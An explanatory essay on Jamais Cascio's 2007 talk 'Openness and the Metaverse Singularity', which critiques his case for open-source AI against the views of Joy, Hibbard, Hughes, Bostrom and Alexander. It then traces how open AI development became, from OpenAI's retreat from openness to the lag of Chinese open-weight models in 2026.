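# Jamais Cascio's 2007 Singularity Summit talk on openness and the Singularity

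## What Cascio argued in 2007

Jamais Cascio is an American futurist. He co-founded the sustainability website WorldChanging and later created Open the Future, the name under which he writes about emerging technology and culture. In September 2007 he gave a talk in San Francisco called "Openness and the Metaverse Singularity". He argued that people building machines more intelligent than themselves should do so in the open, with the public taking part, and preferably with open-source code. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, has the full text on its site.

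The Singularity is the expected point at which machines exceed human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did much to spread the idea. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, described the essential change as "the development of creativity and intellect that surpasses present-day humans". Others used the word slightly differently. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, listed the variants for readers of *Reason* magazine: Vinge's horizon past which nobody can see, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's exponential growth in computing, and the mathematician I. J. Good's machine that keeps improving its own intelligence. Cascio did not choose between them, and his argument depends only on people building the first such machines. IEET's *Jamais Argues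 for an Open Source Singularity* (2007) defines the word as the development of greater-than-human artificial intelligence.

Cascio's host was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian non-profit whose goal was "Friendly AI", meaning advanced AI designed to remain beneficial to people. The institute held its second Singularity Summit at the Palace of Fine Arts on 8 and 9 September, and a reprint of Cascio's talk on the website KurzweilAI dates it to the first day. *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007) announced 17 speakers and a low ticket price of $50, meant to draw a large audience because "only a small group of scientists" knew of the central issues. About 600 people came, by Bailey's count, and Cascio told them that they were too few.

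### The four scenarios

Cascio approached the subject through video games. *Metaverse Roadmap*, which he had written with Smart and Paffendorf earlier that year, outlined how the "metaverse" might develop over the next decade. The word comes from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*, and the paper broadened it to cover the many ways in which virtual space and the physical world were starting to merge. The paper defined four scenarios using two axes. One runs from augmentation, which adds new information or abilities to the real world, to simulation, which models a separate world. The other runs from intimate technologies, which concern the user's identity and actions, to external ones, which provide information about the user's surroundings and control over them. In the talk, Cascio described a role for AI in each scenario.

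| Scenario | Position on the axes | Cascio's example | What AI would do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Worlds | Simulation, intimate | *Second Life* | Replace repetitive bots with virtual people who pass for human-run characters |
| Mirror Worlds | Simulation, external | Google Earth | Analyse flows of data too large for people to make sense of |
| Augmented Reality | Augmentation, external | A display that names the person waving from across the street | Decide what to filter out and what to emphasise |
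| Lifelogging | Augmentation, intimate | A wearable memory that knows where its owner parked | Index the owner's memories, and in doing so learn to imitate the owner's thinking |

Cascio said that none of these systems would have to be self-aware or able to modify itself, but that each could in time lead to that point. He did not explain how. This is the weakest step in the talk, but the case for openness doesn't depend on it, because everything he went on to say applies to a powerful AI of any origin. Cascio also thought that any of the four scenarios could easily be turned into a dystopia, and that the bad versions would all involve very unequal control over information and access to it. Smart and colleagues had already warned that mirror worlds would become instruments of state or corporate control if the powerful restricted access to them.

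Cascio told the audience that scenarios are "not predictions, they're provocations". Cascio (2007), in *Metaverse Roadmap Report*, had likewise called the four worlds perspectives on one metaverse, so all four could arrive together. Smart and colleagues made some predictions alongside the scenarios, and said about half would come true if they had done as well as the best long-range technology forecasters. Cascio's disclaimer applied to the four worlds, but not to his claims about software, trust and secrecy, which he presented as true. He asked the audience not to blame his co-authors for those claims.

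### The argument from hidden bias

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Software carries the choices, biases and desires of the people who make it.
2. The first advanced AIs will carry them too. This holds even for code that evolves by itself and that no human can follow, because people set the goals of the evolution and the test that decides which versions survive.
3. Bias as such is not the danger. It even gives people a lever for making the new machines benefit humanity. The danger is a bias that nobody can see.
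4. People can trust such machines only if they can see what went into them. Trust depends on transparency.
5. Transparency requires openness. Humanity therefore needs what Cascio called an Open Singularity: a transition to advanced AI that is transparent, participatory and available to all.

Cascio gave good examples of bias in software. Some bias is deliberate and visible, such as the digital locks that stop people copying music. Some is deliberate and hidden, and here he mentioned allegations that manufacturers had built voting machines to make election-hacking easy for insiders. Most of it, he thought, is unconscious, because programmers build in whatever seems obviously right to them. He imagined a virtual world in which users cannot make avatars that look like themselves because the designers, without meaning to exclude anyone, have supplied only the bodies of adolescent fantasy. He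 feared that the makers of an AI would likewise say, sincerely, that it has our best interests in mind, but mean something by that phrase that the rest of us do not.

The extension to AI is sound, but it covers only faults that begin with someone's choice. Machine learning systems can also fail through "goal misgeneralisation", which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, defines as a training failure in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data but applies it wrongly to new data. Even if a developer published every decision it made, this fault would not be among them. Cascio also granted that evolved code may stay opaque to human observers, and publishing such code would not make it clearer. By his account, the revealing documents are the goals and the selection test, and asking for those is different from asking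 for the code.

If hidden bias is the problem, somebody other than the maker must be able to examine the system, but not necessarily everybody. Passengers board aircraft whose drawings they have never seen because they believe that competent inspectors have seen them. To conclude that everybody should have access, Cascio needs a further premise, for instance that any small panel of inspectors would share the makers' blind spots or fall under their influence. His distrust of self-selected groups suggests that he believed something like this, but he never stated it. Without it, his argument supports an outside audit (inspection by an independent body with access that the public lacks) just as well.

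Being able to see a decision also doesn't give anyone a part in making it. A company could publish all its code and still ignore readers' opinions. Participation therefore needs a separate argument, which Cascio gave.

### A minimum demand and a preferred route

At a minimum, Cascio wanted what he called an "open access" singularity, in which public discussion of what the transition should look like would extend beyond "a self-selected group of technologists and philosophers". He said Kurzweil's books were a solid first step, but the discussion needed more diverse opinions.

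Cascio had two reasons, one moral and one practical. He argued that if the Singularity will transform everybody's life, then everybody is a stakeholder, and it would be "profoundly unethical" to bring it about without them. He had expressed a similar view in 2006, when Elon University recorded him at the meeting for the Roadmap calling any technology that reduces people's ability to take part in the planet's development "inherently unethical". His practical reason was that decisions that ignore most people's interests are flawed, probably fatally, and would set off conflicts that might themselves threaten human existence.

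Cascio thought the public should be included early as well as widely. He said that balancing the needs of the whole world would be hard in any case, and impossible if democracy came as "a bolt-on addition at the end". He accepted that this might be less efficient, because he considered participation more important than efficiency. He admitted that he did not know how to democratise the Singularity, but concluded that its enthusiasts should work at least as hard on including the world as on the technology. He told the audience that talk of Friendly AI would be meaningless if the few hundred people in the room were the only ones deciding what "friendly" meant.

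Cascio's call for a wider conversation is modest, since it requires developers only to listen, but it leaves out a great deal. He did not name a body that would gather the world's views, explain how to settle disagreements between stakeholders, or say what should happen if the public, once consulted, rejects the technology. The last omission is awkward because a real say over a technology includes the power to refuse it, and Cascio assumed in the rest of the talk that the Singularity would go ahead.

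Cascio's preferred route was to "open source" the Singularity. Open source software has human-readable code that anyone may inspect, change and redistribute. Cascio imagined millions of collaborators examining "the relevant software and models" and helping to create them. They would look for flaws, following the many-eyes argument that people find and fix faults sooner when more of them can inspect a system. They would also make the code reflect a broader range of interests, to remedy its makers' bias. Success at finding flaws would not guarantee this broader range, because volunteers who are excellent at finding bugs may still be a narrow group with the same blind spots as the original programmers.

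### What there is to open in an AI model

In 2007 "opening the code" was a fairly clear idea. It is less clear for a modern AI model, which has several parts that a developer can publish or withhold separately:

- the code, meaning the programs that train the model and run it
- the weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine its behaviour
- the training data from which it learned them
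- the record of training, such as the goals the developers set, the behaviour they rewarded and the tests they used to choose between versions

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service, if at all. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes such a model from the user's side as a hidden procedure that takes in text and returns text. That procedure may involve more than one model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people often call such models "open source" although most of the releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. They also stress that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

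Fully open models exist as well. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) cites OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, as a model whose whole pipeline is published, and Meta's Llama 2 as one released with its weights but not its training data. The Open Source Initiative, which defines "open source" for ordinary software, lets a model qualify with sufficiently detailed information about its training data instead of the data itself, but critics dispute this. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats reproduction as the practical difference, since outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch without its training code and data.

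This distinction matters to Cascio's argument because he located the bias of an AI in human decisions about which characteristics to encourage and which to suppress. Those decisions leave traces in the training data and the training record, which open-weight releases usually withhold. People who have the weights can test the model for bias, compare its behaviour with the developer's claims and retrain it to suit themselves. But they cannot read weights as they can read source code, and if they find a bias, they may be unable to learn who put it there or why. An open-weight release therefore meets Cascio's proposal only in part, because it leaves out the material most important to his argument.

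### Misuse, Bill Joy and the 2004 essay

Cascio acknowledged that bad people can use an open technology too. He conceded that accidents would happen and that a few people would always wish to do harm. But he argued that the same is true in a world of proprietary interests and secrecy, and that secrecy makes it harder to respond to a looming disaster. With openness, he said, millions of people understand the dangerous technology and are ready to detect an attack and defend against it. As precedents he briefly mentioned, without detail, digital security and the global response to SARS, the respiratory disease that spread between countries in 2003.

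Neither precedent closely matches advanced AI. In digital security, a defender who understands a flaw can often write a fix and easily send it to everyone. SARS researchers had no adversary who could read their published findings and adapt. To apply these cases to advanced AI, Cascio has to assume that shared knowledge helps defenders more than attackers, and that defenders can act on it before the damage is irreparable. Both assumptions may be right for some dangers and wrong for others, and Cascio gives no way to tell which.

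Cascio had been making this reply for years. In April 2000 he debated Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who had just published *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired* (Joy, 2000). Joy argued that nuclear weapons had been hard to build because they required rare materials and closely guarded information, while genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need only know-how, not rare materials or large facilities. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", and thought it worse because the new technologies could copy themselves. His remedy was relinquishment, meaning that humanity should give up developing the most dangerous technologies and limit its pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, with international verification modelled on the treaty against biological weapons.

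Cascio (2004) recalled the debate and set out the alternative in *Open the Future*, an essay that the IEET site dates to 19 February of that year. He wrote that bans drive dangerous work underground, into the hands of secretive agencies, corporations and sects, and that those who mean harm will get the technology whatever the rules are. He also argued that if know-how is enough for an attack, it is enough for a defence. He admitted that terrorists and dictators would exploit open information, but said they were already doing so under the old restrictions. His model was the computer virus, where letting everyone read the source code may help a few vandals but also lets many users find and fix the holes. *Article critiquing Bill Joy*, a text posted to a mailing list, answered Joy in the same spirit, invoking what the Dartmouth professor Arthur Kantrowitz had called the "weapon of openness".

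Joy had already considered building defences against each new technology and rejected the idea, because he thought the technologies were too powerful to shield against in the time available and the shields would be as dangerous as the threats. Cascio did not address this objection in either the essay or the talk. He argued that a worldwide swarm of people looking for a defence would find one sooner than an official bureaucracy afraid of taking the blame. That may well be true where a defence exists, but Joy feared that for some technologies there would be none in time.

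The two men were also closer on transparency than Cascio's account of the debate suggests. Cascio fairly described Joy as wanting a top-down international regime, but Joy also wrote that verification would need much transparency and that companies would resist giving up proprietary information. Joy wanted laboratories open to people checking for forbidden work, while Cascio wanted them open to everybody.

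The 2007 passage on misuse repeats the 2004 essay almost word for word, with one change that weakens the claim. In 2004 Cascio wrote that knowledge enables the "control" of knowledge-enabled technologies. In 2007 he wrote that it enables "our defense" against knowledge-enabled "dangers".

The essay is chiefly about terrorists, governments and monopolies, while most of what the talk added concerns the makers of AI. The talk introduced the argument from hidden bias, the insistence on including stakeholders early, the split between a minimum demand and a preferred route, and the appeal to SARS. It mostly omitted policy, and the audience in San Francisco heard nothing as practical as the essay's proposals. The essay lists small steps that a government or laboratory could have taken at once, including lifting the restrictions placed on academic publication after the attacks of September 2001,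 using open software in public institutions (voting machines above all) and placing publicly funded research in the public domain. It also proposes a volunteer computing network, "CivilDefense@Home", to analyse air samples for biological weapons. Cascio said in the essay that half-measures would still be an improvement.

He also left out the 2004 essay's argument that international competition for power drives the push towards a Singularity. He had thought bans were doomed because no nation would risk falling behind its rivals, regardless of treaties. The reasoning is persuasive, and it counts almost as heavily against his own proposal as against Joy's. A government that keeps going for fear of a "singularity gap" has little reason to publish its work and help its rivals catch up. Because the talk omits this competition, it reads as an appeal to the good sense of developers who are free to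 choose openness.

### The claims that evidence can test

Cascio attached no dates to any of this. The talk is a recommendation, which can't be true or false the way a forecast can. But it rests on claims about how the world works, and four of them are specific enough to check.

- **Hidden bias.** Advanced AI will carry biases from its makers that outsiders cannot see while the systems stay closed. It would count against this if outsiders regularly found the serious biases of closed systems by testing them from the outside.
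- **Openness and risk.** Open access to dangerous knowledge "ultimately makes them more manageable", where "them" means the risks. This is a comparison, so a success story about openness settles little unless a similar risk fared worse under restriction.
- **Exclusion and conflict.** Decisions about AI that leave out most of the people affected will provoke conflict. The difficulty here is to separate anger at exclusion from ordinary rivalry over money and power.
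- **Late participation.** Public involvement will fail if it comes only at the end. Cascio said "impossible", which one clear success would refute. A milder version, that involvement achieves less the later it starts, is easier to believe and harder to test.

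## How the talk was received, and the rival views

Cascio's talk drew little response, although the event was well attended. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who also spoke there, estimated the crowd at about 1,000, including more than 40 media outlets, which was higher than Bailey's figure (Omohundro 2007, *The Singularity Summit 2007*). Few surviving accounts discuss Cascio. Bailey described another speaker's call for open-source AI at some length but did not mention Cascio.

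The only record of a reaction in the hall comes from James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist who ran IEET. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, Hughes (2007) told the audience that someone had challenged Cascio, apparently over what international cooperation could achieve. Cascio had answered with the example of the Human Genome Project, which set aside 5% of its funding to study the ethical, legal and social implications of genetic work. This example was more concrete than anything in his prepared text, but it supports only his minimum demand, because paying scholars to study a technology widens the conversation about it without letting the public vote on the research or see the code.

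Online, the novelist Bruce Sterling reposted the passage on hidden bias under the title *We Need an Open Singularity, Noted Futurist Declaims*. Sterling wrote that he was enjoying the talk, even though he thought "artificial intelligence" was so far from the reality of computing that people should drop the term, as they had dropped "phlogiston", the name for a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. These views are compatible, because the argument from hidden bias applies to any software that people rely on, intelligent or not. Sterling's excerpt stopped before Cascio's practical proposals. Tish Shute quoted the open-source proposal in *Artificial General Intelligence in Second Life* (2007), on the blog Ugotrade, but most of the post is about another speaker, the AI developer Ben Goertzel.

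The KurzweilAI reprint attracted few early replies. Several of them attacked democracy, and one reader regretted that there were so few. Cascio returned to the metaverse that December, telling a Stanford University group that if it went wrong it would be a "dark world" with only a few points of light. According to *If The Metaverse Goes Wrong* (2007), the discussion then turned to people's control over their own information.

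No detailed rebuttal of the talk seems to have appeared. The serious arguments for and against Cascio's proposal come from people who were debating open AI independently of him, some at the same summit and some years later.

### Openness as a check on the powerful

Bailey did report a call for open-source AI, but it came from J. Storrs Hall, a research fellow at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. Hall borrowed a comparison from the economist Robin Hanson, who had pointed out that people already live among superhuman psychopaths, in the form of modern corporations, and have survived. Outside audits help restrain corporations. In Bailey's account, less transparent governments are also generally more likely to commit atrocities. Similarly, people can trust AI more when they inspect more of its source code.

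This argument is attractive because nobody has to prove that an AI is benevolent. People have long dealt with powerful agents of doubtful character by watching them. *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* (Orban, 2007) records a similar remark by someone in the audience on the first morning: "Bureaucracy is our way of getting untrustworthy agents to be trusted." But Hall's comparison is a better argument for an outside audit than for open source, because an auditor reads a company's books in confidence and the public sees only the accounts and the auditor's opinion of them. Hall also thought that a very intelligent AI could rewrite any fixed rules in its own code, so one inspection before launch would not be enough.

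Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made a fuller case in *Open Source AI*, which does not cite Cascio. The paper is undated, but Hibbard must have written it after the talk, because it mentions the Singularity Institute's sponsorship of an open-source project that Goertzel was still thinking of launching two weeks after the summit.

Hibbard began with corruption, the risk that people who act on behalf of others will serve themselves instead. Societies guard against it by making those people's decisions visible. Hibbard argued that the people who design and fund superhuman AI act for all of humanity, whether or not they want to. Neither law nor public opinion recognises this, so they may feel no duty to anyone, and the stakes make the temptation intense. He wanted the law to recognise the relationship and the designs to be open. Cascio had worried mainly about sincere developers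 with blind spots, while Hibbard's argument also covers insincere ones.

Hibbard's second argument was about errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, hoped to design an AI with a mathematical proof that it would stay friendly as it evolved. The AI researcher Shane Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that its intentions would hold. Hibbard sided with Legg, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world. He argued that if no proof is possible, the next best safeguard is to have as many intelligent people as possible search the design for flaws. If a proof is possible, it may contain mistakes, and open publication is the best way to find them. This is a better argument than Cascio's appeal to many eyes, since it holds whichever side is right about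 proofs. But it still assumes that people can find the flaws by reading the design, which is doubtful when an AI's behavior depends on learned weights.

Hibbard also expected openness to set a cooperative tone in politics, by reassuring people that they and the experts they trust had a part in the decisions. His evidence was that he had released Vis5D, a visualisation program, as open source in 1989, and none of his fears about doing so came true. He called this evidence anecdotal. It is also irrelevant to the risk of misuse, because few people want to use a program for visualising weather data to do harm.

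### Licences and government ownership

Hughes had worries similar to Cascio's but proposed a different remedy. He expected advanced AI to be dangerous because it might magnify the malice and stupidity of the people who controlled it, or develop aims of its own. He doubted that building it to be friendly would be enough, because its motives could drift or it could edit them itself. He also mocked the idea that "three guys in their shorts" in a laboratory would solve the world's problems.

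Hughes proposed extending rules that societies already accept. A driver needs a licence because a car can kill people, so anyone who wants to run an equally dangerous AI should need one too. Most people think that only governments should own nuclear weapons, so perhaps only accountable, democratic governments should own the most powerful AIs. Unlike Cascio, Hughes gave the public a way to refuse, saying that some technologies might need a ban and that delaying the Singularity might in some situations be better than dying.

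Hughes cited the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, in which 40 countries agreed to restrict trade in cryptographic software, expert systems and supercomputers, as a precedent for international control. He also wanted governments and security firms to build detectors for hostile machine intelligence on top of the networks that already tracked computer viruses. His example was that week's news about the Storm worm, which had infected up to two million machines and launched attacks on researchers who tried to examine it. He acknowledged that the police would need powerful AI themselves, and compared them to a soldier trying to control an elephant on a battlefield.

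Bailey objected that governments can also be psychopaths, and not very bright ones, and that nobody could permanently stop dangerous people from building AIs in secret. The objection about secret projects is serious, but it applies more strongly to open source, which would give those people technology they would otherwise have to invent. Hughes's licences also fit poorly with Cascio's preferred route of open source, because a licence means little once anyone can download the software it covers. They are easily compatible with Cascio's minimum demand for wide public discussion, because a democratic government that controlled AI would need that discussion.

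### Goertzel's two questions

Goertzel, whose company Novamente was developing artificial general intelligence (AI able to pursue many different goals in many different situations), thought it was unclear whether open source would produce powerful AI faster, or whether it would produce safer and more beneficial AI. In the interview in *Artificial General Intelligence in Second Life*, he separated these two questions, which Cascio had treated as one. He said that bad actors can take open code and use it as they like, but that more good people can work on its security. He saw no guarantee of safety in closed development either, because small, secretive teams with good intentions have done plenty of damage.

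The separation matters because speed is a benefit only if safety work keeps up. Ten years later, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom took up both questions in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought that a developer who chose to be more open would plausibly speed the field up, while a general rule requiring openness might slow it down by making research less profitable. He also noted that researchers tend to share safety work anyway, so extra openness does more for the rest of AI research, and safety may fall behind. He considered this effect fairly weak, since a little more openness would change the speed of progress only modestly.

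Goertzel's own plan was a compromise. Novamente's product would stay proprietary, while a separate toolkit called OpenCog would contain its code for representing knowledge and some of its learning methods. Outside researchers could build on the toolkit, and Novamente could use some of their ideas. In an article on the IEET site, Goertzel recalled that Novamente and the Singularity Institute, which had hosted Cascio's talk, gave OpenCog seed funding in 2008. Within about a year of the talk, the institute was helping to fund the kind of open-source project Cascio had recommended. Goertzel had already been considering the project, though, and nothing suggests that the talk prompted it. None of today's leading AI systems descends from OpenCog, and it never became powerful enough to settle either of his questions.

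### The most careless developer

The case against open development became prominent in December 2015, when the newly founded OpenAI promised to make its work available to everyone. Scott Alexander replied with a parable in his blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). In it, some public-spirited people in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They discover a bomb that anyone can build from Model T engine parts, but that destroys half the world if the builder makes a mistake. To prevent a monopoly, they send the instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

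To make the argument behind the parable, Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope is that the best researchers will work for Dr. Good and give him an advantage. If Dr. Good publishes his results, he loses that advantage, because Dr. Amoral can download them and skip the tests. Alexander concluded that openness means "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research".

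Alexander did not think this held in every scenario. If AI improves slowly and is easy to control, he wrote, many people will have roughly equal systems, and the main worry will be who owns them. OpenAI's approach makes most sense in that case. But he thought the danger of monopoly was modest even then. People had once feared that Microsoft would take over the internet, but competitors overtook it, and a government would break up a company that grew too strong. He thought the possible extinction of humanity was clearly the greater danger.

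Yudkowsky put the objection more bluntly, calling OpenAI "basically the worst possible way of doing anything", according to the quotation collection Quotewise. He said the problem was that "nobody knows how to build the thing", presumably meaning a safe one, and never that a secret elite might get AI. Markowitz, in *Will AI save us or destroy us?*, quotes him as saying that on the day OpenAI launched he "realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive". If he is right about the technical problem, Cascio's plan to let the whole world help decide what "friendly" means comes too early, because even perfect agreement on values would be useless until engineers can make a machine follow them.

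A weak point of the race argument is that it depends on Dr. Good being ahead and able to keep his work secret. Alexander partly admitted this. Toward the end of the essay, he reported from conversations with people in the field that several Dr. Amorals were rushing forward and that it was unclear how any Dr. Good could keep up. If careless teams already lead, secrecy protects their work and hides it from everybody who might object.

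### Which things to open

Bostrom made the most careful version of the race argument. He argued that if all developers have the same algorithms, or even the same code, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Suppose that making an AI safe takes six months of extra work after the rest is finished. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work, but one with a one-month lead gives up first place by doing it. The more rivals there are, the likelier it is that at least one of them will go ahead without safeguards. The same applies if a safe AI runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one. Openness can therefore take away the option of being careful, even from developers who want it.

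But "openness" covers several different things, and Bostrom did not judge them all alike.

| What a developer opens | What Bostrom expected | His judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, algorithms and scientific findings | Cheaper and wider use at first; a closer race as superintelligence approaches | Good in the short term, potentially dangerous late on |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Outsiders help to make systems safe | Clearly good, if it does not reveal too much else |
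| Capabilities and expected progress | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | More trust between rivals, and an advantage for projects whose aims many people share | Generally welcome |

He included data in his list of things to open but gave no separate verdict on it.

Cascio's proposal involves two of these kinds of openness. His preferred route, opening the code, is the kind Bostrom feared most, but his minimum demand, a wider public discussion, depends on openness about goals and plans, which Bostrom favoured. The argument from hidden bias also depends more on knowing a developer's goals than on seeing its code, and a developer could disclose its goals without helping a rival much.

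Bostrom also improved on the many-eyes argument. He suggested that outsiders who can examine a system may help make it both more powerful and safer, but that safety gains more. Developers get constant feedback on what an AI can do and much less on whether it is safe, so they can fool themselves more easily about its safety, and outsiders can help correct this. Outsiders may also care more about safety because everybody benefits from it. He concluded that partial openness looked desirable, with enough access for outsiders to contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans.

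He was less encouraging to Cascio about who would benefit from open code. When everybody has the code, the advantage passes to whoever has the most computing power, which people can buy and governments can partly control. Open code might therefore leave influence over the future with much the same people who hold wealth and power today. A breakthrough by a small group could change this, but that would hardly be democratic either.

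### Where the positions part

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, found that people disagreed over openness both inside and outside the AI safety community, and that many people justifiably feared concentrated power. Much of the dispute depends on facts about the future, which both sides were guessing at.

Takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is the clearest case. *SIAI critique*, Hibbard's page on an earlier quarrel with the Singularity Institute, notes that Goertzel had already identified it as a key difference. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel later summarised the institute's fear that an AI without a provably friendly design would probably undergo a "hard takeoff" and then have no place for humans. He thought the argument made sense but did not accept its premises.

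Both sides drew analogies with brains. Alexander observed that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, and only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He reasoned that small changes in the brain had made an enormous difference, so adding simulated neurons to a modest AI might do the same. Hibbard (2016) replied in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the number of connections per neuron in mammals rises with brain size, so an explosive increase in neurons may be hard to achieve. He added that intelligence also needs knowledge, which comes only from interacting with the world and takes time to acquire. Neither analogy is strong evidence, because computers differ from brains in the respects at issue. Bostrom's argument also holds if takeoff is slower than Alexander suggested, as long as the safety work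 takes longer than the leader's advantage lasts.

Hibbard and Bostrom also disagreed about whether defence keeps pace with attack, extending an older disagreement between Cascio and Joy to AI. Hibbard argued that well-meaning people would build better AIs than malicious people and use them to prevent misuse. Bostrom raised the possibility of a microbe that is cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to guard against. With many independent actors, somebody would eventually release it, even if the large majority of people were good. He also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check, because systems built from the same open code may share a flaw and fail together.

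The remaining difference is over who can be trusted with secrets. Alexander preferred constitutional government, but he would rather see Google secretly take over the world than risk extinction. Hughes trusted democratic governments. Hibbard trusted nobody who worked in secret, and asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was really good. In *Open Source AI* he had argued for treating AI differently from nuclear weapons, because owners who use nuclear weapons lose productive capacity and legitimacy, while the owners of a superintelligent AI could use it selfishly and become stronger. His 2016 example was Volkswagen, which used trade secrecy to hide software that cheated on emissions tests. The example only partly supports his view, since researchers exposed the company by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road, without seeing the code.

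Hibbard's alternative also required a good deal of trust. He expected overwhelming public opinion to push governments to detect secret AI projects and shut them down. He thought they could do this because the first human-level systems would need more computing power than most institutions could afford. He expected a few large AIs to dominate even if their code was open, and saw transparency as a way to supervise their owners.

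Bostrom considered whether a developer could avoid the dilemma by starting open and closing later. Early findings would probably spread anyway before they became dangerous, so publishing them has little downside, and the developer could stop before the race became too close. But a developer who keeps the right to close cannot convincingly promise to share the final benefits, and that promise was one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

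## How open AI development became

Cascio defined an Open Singularity as transparent, participatory and available to all. Developers have gone furthest on availability. By December 2026, anyone could download a model about as capable as the best public model of three months earlier. But most developers disclosed little about how they made their models, and the public had hardly any power over them.

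### OpenAI becomes less open

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. They wrote that they would strongly encourage their researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world. Despite the company's name, these commitments did not oblige it to release a finished model.

Within weeks, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the research director of OpenAI, qualified the promise in private. On 2 January 2016 he emailed three other founders about Scott Alexander's essay against open AI development. He accepted that if takeoff were fast and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, open code would help an unscrupulous builder with a lot of hardware. He wrote that as OpenAI came closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should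 benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Elon Musk, another co-founder, replied "Yup".

The public learned of this exchange eight years later, when OpenAI published it in response to a lawsuit from Musk. OpenAI had reserved the right to stop being open, the possibility that worried Bostrom, without telling anyone outside the organization.

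OpenAI became less open in stages. In February 2019 it announced the language model GPT-2 but released only the smallest version, citing possible malicious use. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through its own service. The technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Sutskever told *The Verge* that the company's earlier openness had been wrong, although his email shows that he had expected it to end.

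### Open weights move to China

Meta, by contrast, offered the weights of its language model LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for everyone. Llama 2 followed in July, with a licence that let most businesses use it for free. A year later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter calling open source AI "the path forward". His reasons were partly commercial, because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models and did not want to depend on a rival's. But in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

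By then China had taken the lead in open weights. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek let anyone use and alter the weights and published a paper on the training method, but it did not release the training data. Later that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that he thought his company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source, and that not all his colleagues agreed. In August OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

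Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) included a timeline of key open-weight releases. Of the ten entries since the start of 2025, nine are Chinese and the other is gpt-oss. Lambert still counted Meta among the open-weight developers, but the timeline has no Meta model after July 2024. American policy remained permissive. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

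Competition, which Cascio's talk left out, helped produce much of this openness. It also makes the openness fragile, since a company that publishes model weights for business reasons can stop when those reasons no longer apply.

### How far behind the open models are

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it 93 days behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

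Raschka calculated the lag by taking each open model's score on an index designed for comparing models over time and finding the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December, 29 days later, the lag was 93 days. Because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, comparisons are fairest at launch.

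| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

These figures show no steady trend. Other methods give a similar gap. Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cited an average of four months from the research group Epoch AI. But the measured gap depends on the test. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warned against measuring every model on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its time. They also wrote that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the open models of summer 2026 could do many of the coding jobs that had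 made Anthropic rich. Barry found a longer lag in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

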